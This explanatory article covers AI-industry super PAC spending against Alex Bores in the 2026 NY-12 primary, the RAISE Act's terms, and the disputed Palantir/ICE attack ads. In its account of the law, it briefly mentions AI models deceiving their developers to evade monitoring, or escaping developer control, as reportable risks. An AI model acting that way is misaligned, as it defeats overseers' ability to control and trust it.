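# AI super PACs in the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district

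## The district, the candidates and the law behind the dispute

On June 23, 2026, Democrats in New York's 12th congressional district, which covers the middle of Manhattan, chose their candidate for the US House of Representatives. The primary drew national attention because people in the artificial intelligence industry put large sums into both sides. One of the candidates, the state legislator Alex Bores, had sponsored an AI safety law called the RAISE Act. Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded mainly by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent about $8 million against him. Groups that favour AI regulation, some with ties to OpenAI's rival Anthropic, spent about $19 million to support him. Bores came second, 4,303 votes behind Micah Lasher, another state legislator.

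### A safe seat and a closed primary

The district runs roughly from 14th Street to 110th Street, and Democrats hold a seven-to-one advantage there, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026). The winner of the Democratic primary can therefore expect to beat the Republican in November. The same is true of most House seats in New York City, which is why City & State's *The 2026 NYC congressional primaries to watch* (2026) predicted that most of the competition would come in June.

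The seat was open for the first time in decades. Jerry Nadler, who first won election to the House in 1992 (Ballotpedia, 2026), announced in September 2025 that he would not run again. Until 2022 the two sides of Central Park had separate representatives. New district lines then merged the two seats, and Nadler, from the West Side, beat Carolyn Maloney, from the East Side. In April 2026 City & State (2026) reported that most observers expected the same split again, with Bores as the East Side's candidate and Lasher as the West Side's. As a rough guide to the district's politics, its preview noted that former governor Andrew Cuomo took 37% there in the first round of the 2025 Democratic mayoral primary, while the democratic socialist Zohran Mamdani, who won the nomination citywide, took 33%.

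Only registered Democrats could vote in the primary, because New York's primaries are closed. New York City voters rank candidates in primaries for city offices such as mayor, but not for Congress. Each voter chose one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes won, without needing a majority or a runoff. In a crowded field, an attack on Bores could move his voters to Lasher or to someone else. Each voter who switched to Lasher would change the gap between the two by two votes, but each who switched to another candidate would change it by only one, with no second choice to be counted later.

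### The candidates

Eight Democrats were on the ballot. Bores, 35, had represented the 73rd district in the State Assembly since January 2023, an area that runs up the East Side of Manhattan from Murray Hill to part of the Upper East Side, according to FOX 5 New York's *NY-12 congressional race* (2026). He has a master's degree in computer science and worked in the technology industry before he entered politics, including five years at the data company Palantir.

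Lasher represented the Upper West Side in the Assembly and had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Talking Points Memo called him the "paid-his-dues Democrat" of the field. He had worked for Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and all three supported him.

Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy, was 33, had a large following on social media and had never held elected office. George Conway, a lawyer and television commentator, had left the Republican Party and become one of Donald Trump's best-known critics. He campaigned on impeaching Trump. Nina Schwalbe had worked in public health. The other three were Laura Dunn, a civil rights attorney, Chris Diep, a software engineer, and Patrick Timmins, a lawyer. Ballotpedia found that by April, Bores, Conway, Lasher and Schlossberg led the field in polling, fundraising and local press coverage.

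### Hard money and outside money

A candidate's campaign runs on hard money, meaning contributions made directly to it. Federal law caps these at $3,500 per person per election in the 2025–26 cycle. The primary and the general election count separately, so one donor can give a candidate $7,000 in all. Companies and unions cannot contribute to the campaign from their own funds.

A super PAC is a political committee that may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions, under rules that date from two 2010 court decisions, *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow.org*. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them, but it can make independent expenditures, which are advertisements, mailings and other messages that urge voters to elect or defeat a named candidate. Nonprofits and individuals can make independent expenditures too. A race's outside spending is the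 total of all its independent expenditures and excludes spending by the candidates' own campaigns.

A dollar of outside spending often buys less than a dollar spent by a candidate's campaign. In the 45 days before a primary, broadcasters must sell airtime to candidates at their lowest rates, but they can charge super PACs market rates. A candidate also cannot privately tell a friendly super PAC that its advertisements are a mistake.

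Super PACs must disclose their spending sooner than their donors. Once a group's independent expenditures in a race reach $10,000, it must report them to the Federal Election Commission within 48 hours, and in the last 20 days before the vote it must report each further $1,000 within 24 hours. These reports name the candidate and state whether the money supports or opposes them. Super PACs report their donors in monthly or quarterly filings. The last filing before the June 23 primary covered contributions up to May 31 or June 3, depending on the committee's schedule, so voters could see a late advertisement and its price but might not learn who had paid for it until July. The original donors may remain unknown even then, because a super PAC funded by a nonprofit lists the nonprofit, which generally does not have to name its own donors.

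### What the RAISE Act requires

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies to "frontier" models, the most capable AI systems, which it identifies by the amount of computation used to train them. The name covers two quite different texts. The legislature passed the first in June 2025. Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, but only after lawmakers had agreed to replace most of it, and the replacement became law on March 27, 2026. In New York this is called a chapter amendment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the governor signs the original bill in return for a second one containing the changes she has negotiated.

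The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027. The text published by the New York State Senate defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers.

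A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a safety plan that describes in detail how the company tests for catastrophic risk, responds to the risks it finds, uses outside assessors and guards its unreleased models against theft. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and, every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

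Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of establishing that one has happened or having good reason to believe it has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The state attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish or report, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

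### What changed between June 2025 and March 2026

The bill as it passed in June 2025, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces in full, was shorter and stricter.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
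| Smaller models trained to imitate frontier models ("distillation") | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | No separate rule |
| Scale of harm | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden where the risk of such harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
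| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

The most important change was the loss of the release ban. The June bill would have let the attorney general seek a court order against a developer that released a model with an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Under the amended law, a company that finds alarming results when it assesses a model may publish an honest summary and still release the model, unless its own framework forbids that.

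The switch from computing costs to revenue also exempts some companies from the main duties, because a laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it has much revenue. The distillation rule targeted DeepSeek, the Chinese company that reportedly used distillation to train its models.

A less visible change concerns what counts as an incident. The 72-hour reporting deadline remained, but under the June bill the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. Under the amended law, such a theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

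Some changes went against the industry, including the lower casualty threshold, the 24-hour rule and the quarterly summaries. Large developers must also register with the state, name their main owners and pay for the office that supervises them, and that office may write further rules.

As Bores introduced it, the bill included a yearly independent audit and special protection for whistleblowers. Neither was in the bill that the legislature passed, and MultiState traces their removal to amendments made before the bill reached Hochul. Bores's office considered most of the whistleblower section redundant under existing New York labour law. Some accounts wrongly attribute the removals to the later amendment, including Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the bill before and after that amendment.

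### Who pressed for the changes

The bill met little resistance in the legislature, and the Senate passed it almost unanimously on June 12, 2025, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Most of the opposition came while the bill awaited Hochul's decision. The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress asked her to veto it, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their state lobbying money on bills of this type. American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 in 2025 opposing AI regulation in New York.

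That last figure comes from Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act...*, which also described Hochul's opening offer in December. She proposed replacing the whole bill with a near-verbatim copy of SB 53, a lighter law that California had passed that autumn. The leading AI companies already had to obey SB 53, so a copy in New York would have added little beyond a second attorney general able to enforce it.

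Hochul's stated reason, in her signing memorandum, was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Her critics pointed to donations. Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reported that the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who opposed the bill and backed Leading the Future, and the industry association Tech:NYC had each recently held a fundraiser for her. But Bores had also held one for her, which raised $250,000. Her spokesperson denied that donations influenced her decisions.

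Leading the Future released its first advertisement against Bores in the same week as Hochul's rewrite, more than six months before the primary. One of Lapowsky's unnamed sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared the governor, but that is thin evidence. Many companies and lobbyists were pushing Hochul in the same direction, and according to the same sources her draft went further than Tech:NYC had asked. It is fair to conclude that the industry got much of what it wanted from her, but not that the super PAC was the reason.

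Bores and his co-sponsor in the Senate, Andrew Gounardes, then won back some of the bill's original terms. Hochul had proposed giving companies 15 days to report an incident, as California does, but the sponsors restored the 72-hour deadline. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) also credits them with smaller improvements, such as requiring companies to explain how they "handle" risks, where the California text let them explain how they "approach" them. Bores presented the result as proof that the California law was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The Senate passed the agreed amendment by 58 votes to 1 in January 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026), and the Assembly followed in March.

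By the time Manhattan Democrats voted in June, the release ban had been removed and the remaining duties were half a year from taking effect, so no company had yet had to comply with the law that had made Bores a target. The new office opened its registration portal on November 10, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

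The larger threat to the law comes from the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In September 2026, Hochul announced the New York office's first full-time employee, with Bores beside her. A White House official responded that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American innovation (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Leading the Future had made the same complaint about the RAISE Act in its first advertisement against Bores.

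## Why Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target

Leading the Future's founders announced the group on August 25, 2025, the month before Jerry Nadler said he would retire and about two months before Bores entered the race for his seat. They had already picked New York as one of the first four states where they would work, along with California, Illinois and Ohio. Legislators in all four were writing bills to restrain AI.

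### Who founded the network and who pays for it

In its launch press release, printed in full in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), Leading the Future promised more than $100 million in initial funding. It named as supporters Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. It did not list OpenAI itself.

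Political consultants Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run the network. Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a firm that works for Republicans, and Vlasto has worked for two New York Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer and former governor Andrew Cuomo. The pairing was meant to show that the group would back candidates of either party, but it irritated some allies. NBC News reported in October 2025 that the Trump administration, which also wanted lighter AI rules, disliked the group's ties to Democratic operatives.

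The network consists of super PACs and issue-advocacy nonprofits. Its main nonprofit, Build American AI, runs ads for federal rather than state regulation (Axios, *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025). The super PACs include American Mission and Think Big, the affiliate that paid for the ads against Bores. Leading the Future gave each of these two super PACs $5 million in the first quarter of 2026.

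The group has announced larger totals than its public filings show. It had raised $50.8 million by the end of 2025, including $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) found that it raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all from the two men and their firm. Those amounts add up to about $76 million, but the network put its own total at more than $140 million at the time. Some of the difference may be money held by the nonprofits, which do not report to the Federal Election Commission in the same way, and some may be pledges that donors had not yet paid. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had supplied about two-thirds of the disclosed money.

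### The announcement of November 2025

In *Alex Bores* (2026), an essay for *The Nation*, Bores wrote that he learned by phone on November 16, 2025 that Leading the Future had made him its first target and would spend "millions" against him. Moffatt and Vlasto published their statement the next morning. Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025) reported that they accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the United States in AI. Three weeks later, Bores wrote, the pledge became at least $10 million.

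The pledge was separate from another $10 million that the network had announced shortly before for issue advertising. On November 24, the network launched a campaign of that size to press Congress for a national AI policy that would override state laws, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). The group eventually spent roughly $8 million against Bores, less than it had pledged.

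Bores was an obvious choice because he had sponsored what many people regarded as the most far-reaching AI safety bill to pass a state legislature, and in November it was still waiting for Governor Hochul's decision. He was also running in a district full of journalists, where a fight would attract national coverage. As one of many candidates for an open seat, he would probably lose whatever the group did. Politico's *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* quoted an unnamed person familiar with AI political spending, who described the opportunity as "Defeat one of eight candidates and call it a victory".

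The group also used its money to reward candidates. It released an ad supporting Chris Gober, a conservative lawyer running for Congress in Texas on a promise of American "AI dominance", alongside its first ad against Bores, and spent more than $700,000 on the Gober ad. Gober had little record on AI. Vlasto said the aim was to provide a contrast with Bores.

### The group's own case

Leading the Future mainly argues that AI needs one set of national rules. If each state writes its own, a developer must satisfy all of them, and the strictest state can in effect set policy for the country. In a November statement carried by Newsio, Moffatt and Vlasto called the RAISE Act a "clear example" of ill-informed, bureaucratic state laws, and argued that a patchwork of such laws would hold American companies back and help China. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, made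 the same case at the launch. In a statement quoted in CryptoSlate's *AI coalition launches $100M SuperPAC to shape US tech policy*, he said, "This is also a race with China," and warned that bad policy could make the country lose its economic strength and its security.

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws had some merit in November 2025. The bill then on Hochul's desk would have banned the release of dangerous models, which California's law did not, so the two largest technology states would have imposed different duties. The complaint became much weaker in March 2026, when New York adopted a text close to California's, but Leading the Future kept spending.

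The group also denies that it opposes all regulation, and some of its choices support this denial. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the group endorsed three Democrats who had each said AI needs rules for reasons such as privacy, jobs and the environment. Vlasto said candidates like these would help pass "a strong and smart national regulatory framework".

Its critics reply that no such framework exists. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* reports that the industry tried and failed twice in 2025 to get Congress to stop states from regulating AI. In June 2026 Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, saw "little energy" in Washington for writing federal standards before the midterms. Until Congress acts, blocking state laws leaves developers with few binding safety duties. The argument is also awkward to use against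 Bores, who was leaving the state legislature to run for Congress, which would write the national rules. A preference for federal over state law is no reason to keep him out of Congress. The group must therefore object to the rules he would write there, and he told NOTUS that he wanted more rules for AI development, chatbots and data centers.

Bores has also been accused of representing interests other than his voters', particularly those of Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. Vlasto's version of the charge was more about ideology than commerce. He told Politico that Bores was an "outlier" and belonged to a "'doomer' ecosystem" often associated with effective altruism. That movement uses evidence to direct charitable giving, and some of its members fear that AI could threaten human survival. Bores did take about $420,000 from donors affiliated with AI safety groups in the last quarter of 2025,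 along with another $364,000 from employees of major AI laboratories.

Kovacevich made the commercial argument more directly, describing the network as a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that without that support, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily". His organisation had asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, so he is a party to the dispute, but his account of why the industry organised when it did is plausible. It explains why the network formed better than why it chose Bores. Anthropic announced its $20 million gift to Public First Action, the nonprofit on the other side, in February 2026, three months after Leading the Future had named him. The RAISE Act also binds Anthropic as much as OpenAI.

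### How one defeat could deter many politicians

Many observers thought the group cared less about Bores than about the other politicians watching him. Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the technology industry, pointed out that "one fairly junior congressperson" would have little influence on federal AI law in the next few years. She told Michigan Public, in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, that the super PACs on both sides were largely sending a message to other candidates. If so, the spending was meant to limit what other politicians dared to do.

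In this argument, a state legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill has to guess how likely the industry is to attack the sponsor and how many votes the sponsor would lose if it did. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss of votes, and the legislator sponsors the bill if it seems worth more than that.

Most legislators have never faced a super PAC, so they have little to base these guesses on. When the group spends against one sponsor, it shows that it carries out its threats, which raises other legislators' estimate of the chance of an attack. If the sponsor then loses, they are also likely to raise their estimate of the damage an attack would do. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, and any of them can follow the race in the news, so one campaign may influence thousands of decisions.

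As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a legislator would accept a drop of up to 2 percentage points in the chance of re-election to sponsor an AI bill. Before the race, the legislator expects a 5% chance of being attacked. The legislator thinks it equally likely that such attacks lower a candidate's chance of winning by 20 points or do nothing, so the average loss from an attack is 10 points. The expected loss is 5% of 10 points, or half a point, so the legislator sponsors the bill.

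Now the group attacks someone else, an underdog who would lose seven times in ten without an attack and nine times in ten if attacks work. After seeing the money spent, the legislator raises their estimate of the chance of being attacked to 15%. The rest depends on the result and on how the legislator interprets it.

| Invented example | Chance of attack | Expected damage if attacked | Expected cost | Sponsors the bill? |
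|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the race | 5% | 10 points | 0.5 points | Yes |
| Underdog loses; legislator concludes that attacks work | 15% | 20 points | 3 points | No |
| Underdog loses; legislator allows for the poor odds | 15% | about 11 points | 1.7 points | Yes |
| Underdog wins | 15% | 5 points | 0.75 points | Yes |

The second and third rows describe the same defeat. A legislator who remembers that the candidate was likely to lose anyway raises their estimate of the probability that attacks work only from 50% to 56%. One who takes the defeat as proof that attacks work drops the bill. Legislators act on what they believe about the ads, so the ads can change their behaviour even if they had no effect on the vote. A win by the underdog would be much stronger evidence, cutting the estimate to 25%. Even then, the expected cost would stay above its starting level because the group has shown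 that it is willing to spend.

In April 2026, Eric Neyman, who had been urging people to donate to Bores since October 2025, argued that Leading the Future mainly wanted "to make an example out of him", not to lower his chances of winning. Because Bores was an underdog, Neyman reasoned, the group could expect to claim credit for his defeat whether or not it had caused it, and other officials would then avoid AI safety for fear of the same treatment. Neyman believed that the attacks had so far helped Bores by bringing him favourable coverage, and put his chance of winning at 30%, up from 20% in October. He still declined to call the strategy a mistake, because attacks that help their target a little can still frighten other legislators if the target loses. He also expected politicians to draw very different lessons from a one-point win and a one-point loss, although he thought they should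 not.

He was raising money for Bores, so it helped him to argue that the race mattered far beyond Manhattan. The argument also depends on politicians and their advisers misjudging the effect of the attacks, even though they have strong reasons to find out what wins elections. If it became widely known that the attacks had helped Bores, his defeat should not frighten anyone who had followed the race closely. But a legislator may not wait for a careful analysis, and months of hostile advertising are unpleasant even for a candidate who wins.

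The group's budget also limits the threat. At $10 million a race, even $140 million would pay for only 14 campaigns, so most legislators who vote for an AI bill could safely assume that the group wouldn't target them. The threat is much more serious for lead sponsors, who are few. Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative, told Politico that she and Bores belonged to a group of about 20 technology-minded legislators from around the country who talk regularly, and that many of them were watching his race. Opposing a legislator in a state race would also cost far less than opposing a candidate in a congressional primary in Manhattan.

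An organisation that only wanted Bores to lose would have done many of the same things. Asked about the group's ads, Vlasto said, as an ordinary campaign consultant would, that it would run whatever campaign was "most effective". The early announcement is harder to explain that way. Naming Bores seven months before the vote, with a large sum attached, gave an underdog publicity and a reason to ask for donations. It might have scared off some of his donors and endorsers, but its most obvious use was to let people outside the district know what he was being punished for. Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group that favours regulation, saw the first two ads as similar warnings to legislators. In his view, the first, which attacked the RAISE Act, showed them what had provoked the group, and the second, about Bores's work at Palantir, showed them how rough the treatment would be.

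### Who first spoke of making "an example"

Bores told readers of *The Nation* in June 2026 that the group's founders "said publicly" that they wanted to "make an example" of him, but he did not say where or when. The phrase does not appear in the launch release or in the November 17 statement as CNBC reported it. In that statement, Moffatt and Vlasto called the RAISE Act an "example" of a patchwork law.

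The group's opponents had expressed the idea earlier. In Politico's March feature, Billen said that the group wanted "to scare other legislators into submission", and Bores said that it was trying "to intimidate anyone from making this an issue". Neyman used the phrase itself in April, as his own description of the strategy. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise presented the attacks as a signal that anyone who stood up to the big AI companies was "doomed".

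The founders' public statements were milder. Their launch release promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" and also "those who support that agenda", so they were open from the start about targeting individual politicians. Vlasto added that he wanted to make Bores look like an outlier. Without a dated quotation from Moffatt, Vlasto or one of their donors, "make an example" is best treated as a description by Bores and his supporters. It may well be accurate, and some people with no stake in his campaign reached a similar view. Kovacevich, who sided with the industry over the RAISE Act, told Rogelberg that such spending was partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". He thought this was equally true of the groups backing Bores, which wanted to show that a politician who leads on AI regulation can count on their help.

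### The Fairshake precedent

The strategy had a recent model in Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 Fairshake campaigned against Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running for the US Senate in California. Porter came third in the primary, and only the top two candidates advanced to the general election. That autumn the industry's super PACs helped unseat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and supported friendlier candidates from both parties. Two of the Democrats they backed, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, later voted for a major cryptocurrency law.

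Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes Fairshake's method as building a very large fund, punishing candidates who favour regulation and rewarding allies in both parties. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found AI donors "closely tracking" this method. Leading the Future also shares staff and funders with Fairshake. Vlasto is Fairshake's spokesman, and Andreessen Horowitz was among Fairshake's largest funders.

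Nobody has shown that Fairshake's money defeated Porter. She was well behind Adam Schiff in fundraising and endorsements, and Schiff's own advertising helped the Republican Steve Garvey take second place. Fairshake still got the credit, and Billen told Politico that the crypto industry had "scared all Democrats into submission" on its issue. If he is right, Fairshake gained a fearsome reputation from a defeat it may not have caused, so the step that looks weakest in the deterrence argument has happened at least once.

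Bores and Porter both ran for open seats, so neither race could show whether an industry can remove a sitting member of Congress, as Brown's defeat seemed to. But Porter ran in a state of 39 million people and Bores in a district of under 800,000, so the same sum of money came to about fifty times as much per resident in his race. His district also has the highest income per person of any in the country, and its voters are unusually well educated. They may be more likely to read about who paid for an advertisement, though they could also see far more of these ads than Californians saw of Fairshake's.

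AI also differed from crypto as an issue. "People don't really think about crypto unless they are in the industry," Bores told Politico. "Everybody is thinking about AI." Polling only partly supported him. In a Gallup poll that NOTUS cited, 80% of Americans supported AI safety rules even if they slowed development. But when the research firm Blue Rose asked voters about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, so a candidate could not count on it to decide many votes.

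The largest difference was that an organised group was ready to fund the other side. Porter had no such group to match Fairshake's spending for the crypto industry. In mid-November 2025, around the time Leading the Future named Bores, two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, launched Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Carson called it the "countervailing voice" that the crypto fight had lacked, and told NOTUS that candidates should not have to fear "the Death Star" turning up at their door if they raised AI policy. Public First's Democratic arm entered the Manhattan race in February 2026 with $450,000 for Bores, when Leading the Future had already spent $1.1 million against him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

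Leading the Future's first attack on Bores was about the RAISE Act. He had expected the group to follow the crypto industry's model, in which the ads generally didn't mention crypto. "I'm sure they won't come after me on AI," he told Politico before the attacks began, "because they're in the wrong."

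## What the attack ads said

Bores correctly predicted the later attack ads but not the first. In December 2025, Leading the Future's affiliate Think Big attacked his AI law. From January, it attacked his years at the data company Palantir, and later the money behind his campaign.

### December 2025: the RAISE Act

The first ad lasted 42 seconds. Over ominous music, the narrator warned that the bill would produce "a chaotic patchwork of state rules", hold back new technology, put New Yorkers out of work and leave the public no safer. The screen showed a grim picture of Bores above the state capitol in Albany.

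The ad moved from the bill to the people around Bores, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*, Politico's March feature. It showed a *New York Times* story about the fundraiser he had co-hosted for Governor Hochul, which "proponents of effective altruism" had attended. It then showed Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive who gave heavily to effective altruist causes before he went to prison for fraud. The narrator asked whether he and Bores were "really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids". Vlasto admitted to Politico that he had put Bankman-Fried in an orange jumpsuit for the ad. The connection between the two men was thin, since police arrested Bankman-Fried in December 2022, a few weeks before Bores took his seat in the Assembly.

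Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which lists the network's Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings by date, shows none about Bores before December 10, 2025, when Think Big reported spending $118,350 against him. Some press coverage mistakenly dates the first attacks to August 2025, when Bores was not yet a candidate. The network did not name him as a target until November. The mistake may come from the group's start date, since the first financial report that Leading the Future (2026) filed covers the period from August 15, 2025.

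### January 2026: Palantir and ICE

On January 23, Think Big reported spending $326,000 on its second ad, a 30-second television and online spot about ICE, the federal immigration agency, which uses Palantir's software. In the clip that opens The Ezra Klein Show's *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* (2026), the narrator says Bores made "hundreds of thousands of dollars" from "building and selling the tech for ICE". The narrator also says he spent his time at Palantir "enabling ICE and powering their deportations". Wright, in the CNN report *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*, says that Bores's LinkedIn page flashes up while the narrator talks about Palantir's work for the agency. The ad also said, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech. Manhattan is smarter than that."

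Over the following weekend, Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter. The letter, quoted in City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026), accused the group of "false and defamatory statements" that harmed his campaign and professional standing. The campaign also wrote to the television stations. Federal law bars broadcasters from censoring a candidate's own ads, but they may refuse a super PAC's ad and can be sued for libel if they run a false one. According to the letter, Think Big had placed the ad so late on Friday that stations could not pull it before Monday. Campaign consultants told City & State that such letters are fairly common, though campaigns reserve them for ads they consider outright lies.

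Think Big kept the ad up. Vlasto responded by accusing Bores of hypocrisy, saying he had spent years "working inside the very systems he attacks". He then called on Bores to disclose what products he had worked on at Palantir, whether ICE had used them and how much he had earned. The request was strange because Think Big had just told Manhattan viewers that ICE ran on Bores's technology and that he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars from it. Vlasto offered no evidence for either claim.

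### What Bores did at Palantir

Bores joined Palantir as a data scientist in November 2014 and left in March 2019, according to City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026), published a few days before the ad. By the time he left, he was one of a few people leading the company's work for the federal government. He says he worked on contracts with agencies including the Department of Justice and Veterans Affairs, but never on the one with ICE. His spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, said he had turned down a government request to add immigration work to a Justice Department contract. He is also named on a 2018 patent for a database system. The campaign said the Justice Department had used this software to read loan records from big banks, and that ICE had not used it.

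Nobody has produced evidence that contradicts Bores's statement that he did not work on the ICE contract. The statement still rests mostly on his word and his campaign's, and even if it is true, code he wrote could have reached ICE. But the ad made a positive claim, so the burden of proof was on Think Big. "Hundreds of thousands of dollars" is believable as his total pay over more than four years at a technology company, but the ad presented it as what he had earned from ICE.

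His account of why he left is harder to check, and the dates only partly fit it. Palantir was working with ICE before he arrived. Early in Trump's first term, the company said it served only Homeland Security Investigations, the branch of ICE that pursues trafficking and terrorism, not the branch that deports people. In 2017 *The Intercept* reported that the deportation branch could also use Palantir's case management system. In 2018 more than 200 employees signed a letter of concern to the chief executive, Alex Karp, according to *The war inside Palantir* (Dwoskin and MacMillan, 2019) in *The Washington Post*. In December 2019 a Palantir product manager was still telling a conference that the contract was with a "distinct group" that had no part in deportations (Fortune, 2019).

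Bores stayed for about two years after the problem became public. In 2022 he said he quit "when they made the decision to renew" the contract without safeguards he had recommended, but Palantir renewed it in August 2019, five months after he left. Cass said that he had seen the renewal coming and made plans to leave once it was clear that the company would not keep its software from being used in deportations. She also said that he gave up an offer of stock options and refused to sign a non-disclosure agreement. He had another job lined up at a company that made anti-money-laundering software for banks. When asked how he had objected inside Palantir, he mentioned only conversations with colleagues.

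On February 13, Bloomberg Law's *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (2026) reported that Bores had faced a claim over sexual comments while at Palantir, and that accounts of how he left conflicted. Bores disputed the report's version of his departure and continued to say that he had resigned on principle. He told Fast Company, in remarks that Developments Today reprinted, that he "quit seven years ago over the ICE contract".

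The Bloomberg report bears on Bores's motives for resigning, not on what he built. His motives matter because he had made the resignation part of his case to voters. But people leave jobs for more than one reason, so the complaint and the objection to ICE could both be real. The evidence supports a weaker charge than the one Think Big made. Bores helped lead the federal business of a company that had ICE as a customer, and he was slow to leave. An ad making that charge would have been fair, and perhaps damaging enough.

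Several people outside Bores' campaign thought the ad went too far. In Fast Company's *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores*, two current and three former Palantir employees called the attacks opportunistic, and some of them thought the ads misrepresented his record. Others said Palantir's approach to ICE had changed since he left, which would make "ICE is powered by Bores' tech" a doubtful description of 2026 even if he had once worked on the contract. Ezra Klein, the *New York Times* podcast host, agreed that Bores had worked for Palantir but described the rest as "not what you might call true", as quoted in *Ezra Klein interviews Alex Bores*.

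### Why a group formed over AI attacked him on immigration

Vlasto told Politico the reason: "In a Democratic primary, that's going to be a potent issue." Most Democrats wanted more regulation of AI, so an ad about the strict AI law Bores had written risked making him more popular.

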